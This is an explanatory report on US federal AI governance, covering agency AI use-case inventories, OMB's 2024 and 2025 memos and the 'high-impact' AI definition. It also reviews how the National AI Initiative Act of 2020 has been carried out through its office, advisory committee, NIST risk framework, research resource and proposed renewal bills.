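OMB issued the memo on March 28, 2024, about two and a half years late. The whole delay fell within Biden's term. Until then, agencies had no guidance on which to base their plans, and no detailed policy supported the principles in EO 13960.

The Act also gave a legal basis, lasting until December 2025, to a center of AI expertise at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency. It required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to create or update a job category for AI work and forecast how many employees agencies would need in it. By May 2024 OPM had produced the forecast but not the job category.

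### The inventories become law

In December 2022, Congress put the inventory requirement into statute through the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defense authorization. The U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* directs OMB to require agencies to maintain inventories for five years, starting within 60 days of enactment, so the requirement runs until about February 2028.

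The statute adopted only part of the order's process. It covers preparing, sharing and publishing inventories, but GAO's summary of the inventory section includes no equivalent of the order's fix-or-retire plan. OMB had to address that part later.

### The 2024 memo

The late memo, M-24-10, turned some of the order's principles into working rules. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, according to ITPro's *The White House wants US government agencies to hire a chief artificial*, and large departments also had to set up AI governance boards. Agencies had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety and apply safeguards to them, including impact assessments and independent evaluation. After December 1, 2024, agencies had to stop using any such system that lacked the safeguards unless they had an extension or a waiver.

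The first firm deadline for switching off non-compliant AI had little immediate effect because most of the riskier systems got an extension. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counted 227 uses affecting rights or safety as of December 16, 2024. OMB had given 206 of them, about 91%, up to another year to comply. OMB reviewed the agencies' reasons and their plans for limiting risk in the meantime, and sometimes the alternative was to interrupt an important service.

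### The 2025 memo and "high-impact" AI

Trump's second administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025, before those extensions ran out. The new memo kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards and the yearly inventories. It merged the rights and safety categories into one category, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put its minimum practices in place.

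For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and keep it under human oversight. It must also take feedback from users and the public where appropriate, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency must safely discontinue any use that does not meet these standards. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB and recertify it each year.

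These rules are much more concrete than the order's nine principles, so it matters a lot which uses they cover. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, called this definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out that such systems usually inform a human decision. It can be hard to tell whether the AI's output is a principal basis for that decision. Friedler thought that asking whether AI is part of the process at all would be a clearer test.

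It would be clearer, but it might cover a tool that only retrieves documents for a caseworker. The current test can cover too little, since an agency can often keep a system out of the category by having an employee make the final decision. In the 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, and many cited the "principal basis" wording.

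In August 2026, for example, OPM advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An applicant who ranks low on an AI-assisted list might reasonably disagree.

### The latest counts

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

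| Inventory | Reported uses | Uses in the higher-risk category |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | about 1,200 | No such category |
| 2024, first count | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, later count | 2,133 | about 340 (16%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | about 430 (12%) |

News reports disagree about the growth in AI use cases because there are two totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, measured from 1,757. FedScoop's figure of nearly 70% fits the later total of 2,133, which appears in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). FedScoop's figure is probably better, since the first count for 2024 was incomplete.

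Part of the remaining growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, and told FedScoop this was mainly because it now reported research uses it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase falls to about 51%. NASA had been one of the two agencies with the most uses in fiscal 2022, so its figures seem to depend more on how it read the instructions than on how much AI it had.

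Agencies' use of AI has still clearly grown. At 11 agencies that GAO compared, reported uses nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose about ninefold. But a use case is a poor unit of measurement, because a pilot project and a chatbot for 10,000 employees each count as one. In the 2025 inventory, 1,818 uses, about half the total, were deployed or in pilot projects, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Roughly 9% had been retired.

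Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the number of agencies reporting AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. OMB counted 56 agencies for 2025, but that figure may include some that submitted a report without listing individual uses. The quality of the entries has not improved as steadily. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less detail on its safeguards for 2025 than the year before.

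Some agencies published their inventories very late. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general was asking for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. In 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, which had carried out only four of them by July 2025.

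### What is still in force

EO 13960 remains in force. GAO's 2025 review lists three of the order's requirements as current: agencies must inventory their AI uses every year, check existing AI against the order every year, and use voluntary consensus standards where practical. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) still cites the order as one of its legal bases.

The inventories no longer depend on the order alone. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) is also based on the Advancing American AI Act and memo M-25-21. If a president revoked EO 13960, the Act would still require inventories until early 2028. After that, unless Congress extends the requirement, only the order and the memo will require them, and the executive branch can withdraw both.

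The newer rules also cover more agencies and products than the order did. Independent regulators now have to report under M-25-21, and the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites that memo and the AI in Government Act instead of EO 13960. The order exempted common commercial products, but OMB concluded that the statute did not allow agencies to omit them entirely, so agencies now report them in a shorter, consolidated form.

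The nine principles have less protection in law. The Advancing American AI Act requires OMB only to "consider" them when it writes guidance, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. M-25-21 assigns a council of chief AI officers to advance them. The memo's minimum practices are more demanding, but they apply only to high-impact AI. For the other 88% of reported uses, the order's principles are probably still the closest thing to a government-wide standard, and the minimum practices don't require agencies to retire systems that fall short of those principles.

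## The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and its office

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is a federal statute on AI research, education and standards. It created the National AI Initiative, a program that runs until 2031, and set up an office and several committees to coordinate the program and advise on it. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The Act doesn't regulate private companies. A president can't revoke it, but the White House has a lot of control over how actively the government carries it out.

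The National AI Initiative is legally separate from the similarly named American AI Initiative of EO 13859. ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* confused the two, reporting that the new office would oversee the initiative Trump had launched by executive order.

### How it became law

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 6216 in March 2020. The House then added it to the defense authorization bill, where it became Division E. Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so members often attach unrelated proposals to it.

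Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23, 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted Congress to repeal Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and he objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers. The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto on December 28, and the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, completing the only override of Trump's first term.

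### What each body can do

The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), assigns work to several bodies but gives most of them little power.

| Body | Job | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Office | Supports the committees, acts as a contact point, consults the public and spreads expertise among agencies | Cannot give orders to agencies or control their spending |
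| Interagency committee | Writes a strategic plan, proposes a joint budget and reports to Congress on spending each year | OMB and Congress decide on the money |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Outside experts review the Initiative and recommend changes | Advice only |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force | Plans a shared computing and data service for researchers | Advice only; ends 90 days after its final report |
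| National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies | Choose and fund AI research institutes | Need appropriations from Congress |
| NIST | Writes the risk framework and helps develop standards | Nobody has to follow the framework |

Most of the important decisions therefore stay with the agencies that were already making them. NSF and the Energy Department still choose which research to fund.

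The interagency committee comes closest to central control. Its strategic plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for judging how agencies carry out the Initiative, and the advisory committee must review progress against those metrics. The design is sensible, but the Act sets no consequence for an agency that falls short, and the interagency committee is made up of representatives from the agencies whose work it is supposed to evaluate.

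### What Congress added

When the White House launched the new office, it listed the existing policies that the Act had "codified into law and expanded". The statute supports most of the list.

| White House claim | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| The five main parts of the American AI Initiative became law | The same broad subjects, but not the order's instructions on regulation or foreign competitors |
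| The Select Committee on AI became permanent | OSTP must "establish or designate" an interagency committee, which need not be the Select Committee |
| The AI research institutes became law | Correct, subject to funding |
| Regular updates to the research plan became law | Correct, at least every three years |
| Work on standards grew to include a risk framework | Correct |
| Work on data and computing grew to include a plan for a research resource | Correct, though the Act ordered only the plan |
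| The yearly total of AI research spending became permanent | The Act requires yearly reports to 15 congressional committees, but the Initiative ends in 2031 |

The list's biggest omission is the advisory committee, which had no equivalent in EO 13859. Its members must include people from universities, companies and civil society. The committee must advise on 13 subjects, including job losses, progress toward artificial general intelligence, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. A subcommittee on law enforcement must consider bias in facial recognition, among other things.

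Congress also told the office to consult civil rights and disability rights groups, and required institutes that focus on one sector, such as health, to study ethics and safety in that sector. These additions made the social effects of AI more prominent than in the executive order. But Congress left out the order's instructions on regulation, so OMB's memo M-21-06 has no basis in the Act.

### Authorized and appropriated money

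The Act authorized about $6.35 billion over five years. An authorization permits spending up to a stated sum, but agencies receive money only when Congress passes an appropriation. The NIST figures are in a separate section of the U.S. Code because Congress wrote NIST's duties into that agency's own statute.

| Fiscal year | NIST, $ million | NSF, $ million | Energy Department, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
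| 2021 | 64.0 | 868.0 | 200.0 |
| 2022 | 70.4 | 911.4 | 214.0 |
| 2023 | 77.4 | 957.0 | 229.0 |
| 2024 | 85.2 | 1,004.8 | 245.0 |
| 2025 | 93.7 | 1,055.1 | 262.2 |

The remaining $10 million was for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 2021. The sums grow by almost exactly 10% a year for NIST, 5% for NSF and 7% for the Energy Department, so Congress probably applied a growth rate to the first year's figure instead of estimating what each year's work would cost.

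It's hard to say how much of its $390.7 million NIST received. Congress funds most of the agency's laboratory work through a single account, so the appropriations acts have no matching line for AI. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed a decision by Senate appropriators to fund NIST's whole request for fiscal 2025. But Congress never passed the committee's bill. It funded the government for the rest of the year under a stopgap law that kept most spending near its 2024 level.

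Congress provided up to $10 million for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is about a ninth of the amount authorized for NIST's AI work in 2025, but the comparison is loose because the center is only part of that work.

### The National AI Initiative Office

OSTP opened the office on January 12, 2021, eight days before Trump left office, with Lynne Parker as its founding director. The White House described it as a "central hub" that would oversee and implement the national AI strategy. The statute is much more modest. It gives the director four duties:

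- support the interagency and advisory committees;
- serve as the contact point on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities, states and others;
- hold regular public outreach;
- help agencies get access to technology and expertise that the Initiative produces.

The office can't order agencies to change their programs, and it has no power to approve their AI budgets or demand their data. The Act also doesn't authorize money for the office itself. It provides for "sufficient staff", including people on loan from other agencies, and requires OSTP to send Congress a yearly estimate of the office's costs and each agency's contribution. An office like this depends heavily on the White House's interest.

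Parker stayed on under Biden and left in August 2022. It is unclear whether the office still does anything. In September 2025, GAO listed it among ten federal groups with a role in overseeing or advising on AI, but the description largely repeats the statute and doesn't name a director or say how many staff the office has. OSTP declined to meet GAO for the review but sent written comments, which it could have used to correct the entry if the office had closed. The listing is therefore some evidence that the office had not closed.

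The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that January, credits OSTP with coordinating the Initiative but doesn't mention the office in its account of the Act. OSTP was still active and led the work on Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations for agencies. The office's duties may have passed to OSTP's other staff. The Act would allow this, because OSTP's director can "designate" an existing office for the job.

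The office therefore still exists in law, but neither document shows whether anyone runs it or describes anything it has done recently.

### The advisory committee

The Act required the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to deliver its first report by January 1, 2022, but the Commerce Department did not appoint any members until April 2022, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*.

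The committee was productive for the next three years. Its first annual report, in May 2023, set out 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House, according to NAIAC (2024). A second followed in May 2024. NAIAC (2025) also lists recommendations on government purchasing of AI, generative AI, and applying NIST's framework in a way that respects people's rights. It's difficult to tell how much of this advice changed policy, because the Act doesn't require the president to respond to it.

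On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee approved a draft report on ten priorities for the new administration, MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* reported. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) said the report would go to NIST and the commerce secretary before reaching the White House. The January 28 meeting seems to have been the committee's last public one.

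The committee has not formally closed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* marks several other committees as terminated, but not this one. As of July 22, 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* still invited nominations and suggested that members might advise on the AI Action Plan. But the committee had no meetings scheduled, and people had to email NIST to find out who its members were.

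NAIAC still exists legally but looks dormant, although NIST's call for nominations suggests that the Commerce Department may want to revive it. Federal advisory committees normally expire after two years unless the government renews them, but the Act exempts NAIAC from that rule. It could therefore stay on the department's list without meetings or even members.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

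The framework has had more influence outside government than any other part of the Act. Congress asked for common definitions of qualities such as safety, fairness and explainability, along with methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also required the framework to be voluntary and barred NIST from prescribing particular products.

NIST published it on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year deadline. The framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications:

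1. **Govern.** The bank decides who is responsible for the system and how much risk it will accept.
2. **Map.** It works out how staff will use the system, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
3. **Measure.** It tests the system, for example by comparing error rates for different groups of applicants.
4. **Manage.** It decides which risks to deal with first, then fixes the system, limits its use or switches it off.

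The framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate. This makes it usable in almost any industry, but it also allows two companies to follow it and reach very different decisions about similar systems. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024.

A voluntary framework can acquire legal force when laws refer to it. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, lets a company use compliance with the generative AI document as part of a defense. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, that would make the framework binding on federal agencies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

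The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. In January 2026, the House Science Committee still described this as a recommendation, and it is unclear whether NIST has since made the changes. The statute requires the framework to define fairness, bias and ethics, among other subjects, so NIST could change how it treats them but couldn't drop them unless Congress amended the law.

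### The National AI Research Resource

Training advanced AI takes more computing power than most universities can afford. To address this, the Act proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power, data sets, software tools and support. As a first step, Congress created a task force to decide whether the system was feasible and how to set it up. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations.

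The task force published its final report in January 2023 and estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress didn't provide the money. NSF opened a smaller pilot in January 2024, as Biden's AI order required, with computing power and other support from agencies and technology companies.

The pilot continued after the change of president, even though Trump revoked Biden's order. The AI Action Plan called for building on it, and NSF then announced an operations center to expand it, according to the House Science Committee. It is one of the few parts of the Act that both administrations have developed.

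The National AI Research Resource still lacks a statute of its own. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource in law (House Science Committee, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, told colleagues that without shared resources, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reported. The committee had also approved a version in 2024, but it never became law.

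### The research institutes and the strategic plan

NSF and its partners announced the first seven AI research institutes in August 2020, before the Act passed. The Act gave the program a legal basis and set rules for it. Each institute works either on AI in a particular sector, such as farming or health, or on a general problem, such as trustworthiness. It brings together public and private organizations and must compete on merit for funding, which is awarded for five years at a time. All the money must stay in the United States.

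NSF and its partners added 11 institutes in 2021 and seven in 2023, bringing the total to 25. In July 2025, NSF announced a further $100 million for five institutes and a central hub. The program was already growing before the Act, so the Act probably did more to make it durable than to start it.

The strategic plan has been less regular. The Act set a deadline of January 1, 2023, and the Biden administration published an update in May 2023. The three-year limit made the next one due by May 2026. NSF asked the public for ideas in April 2025, and the AI Action Plan recommended that OSTP lead the publication of a new version. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's paper mentioned the request for ideas but no finished plan. If OSTP hasn't published one since, it has missed the deadline, and the government is judging its AI research against goals that predate most of the recent progress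 in AI.

### Expiry and proposals for renewal

The Initiative ends on January 1, 2031, ten years after the Act became law. NIST's duty to maintain the risk framework has no end date because it is in NIST's own statute. The spending authorizations for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department expired at the end of fiscal 2025. Congress can still fund the same work, but appropriators no longer have a current spending target.

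The January 2026 hearing was partly meant to prepare for reauthorizing the Act. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a group that favors lower taxes and limited government, argued in its *Written Submission for the Record* (2026) that Congress should use reauthorization to give programs such as AI evaluations a firmer legal basis. These programs currently rely heavily on executive branch coordination, which can change with each president.

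The main bills since then would add to or build on the 2020 Act. Lieu and Obernolte introduced the broadest of them, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in April. It would write NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into the 2020 Act and authorize $10 million for it in fiscal 2027. The center, which began in 2023 as Biden's AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models. The bill would give the center no power to regulate companies or make them share data, and agencies couldn't base regulation of companies on information that companies gave the center. The bill's table of contents lists the research resource, but no section on extending the Initiative or reviving its office.

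Obernolte's narrower *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also add the center to the 2020 Act and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. The science committee approved the bill unanimously at the June meeting. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

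Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would put both the center and the research resource into law, but it would also override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious. The full House does not appear to have voted on any of these proposals. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.
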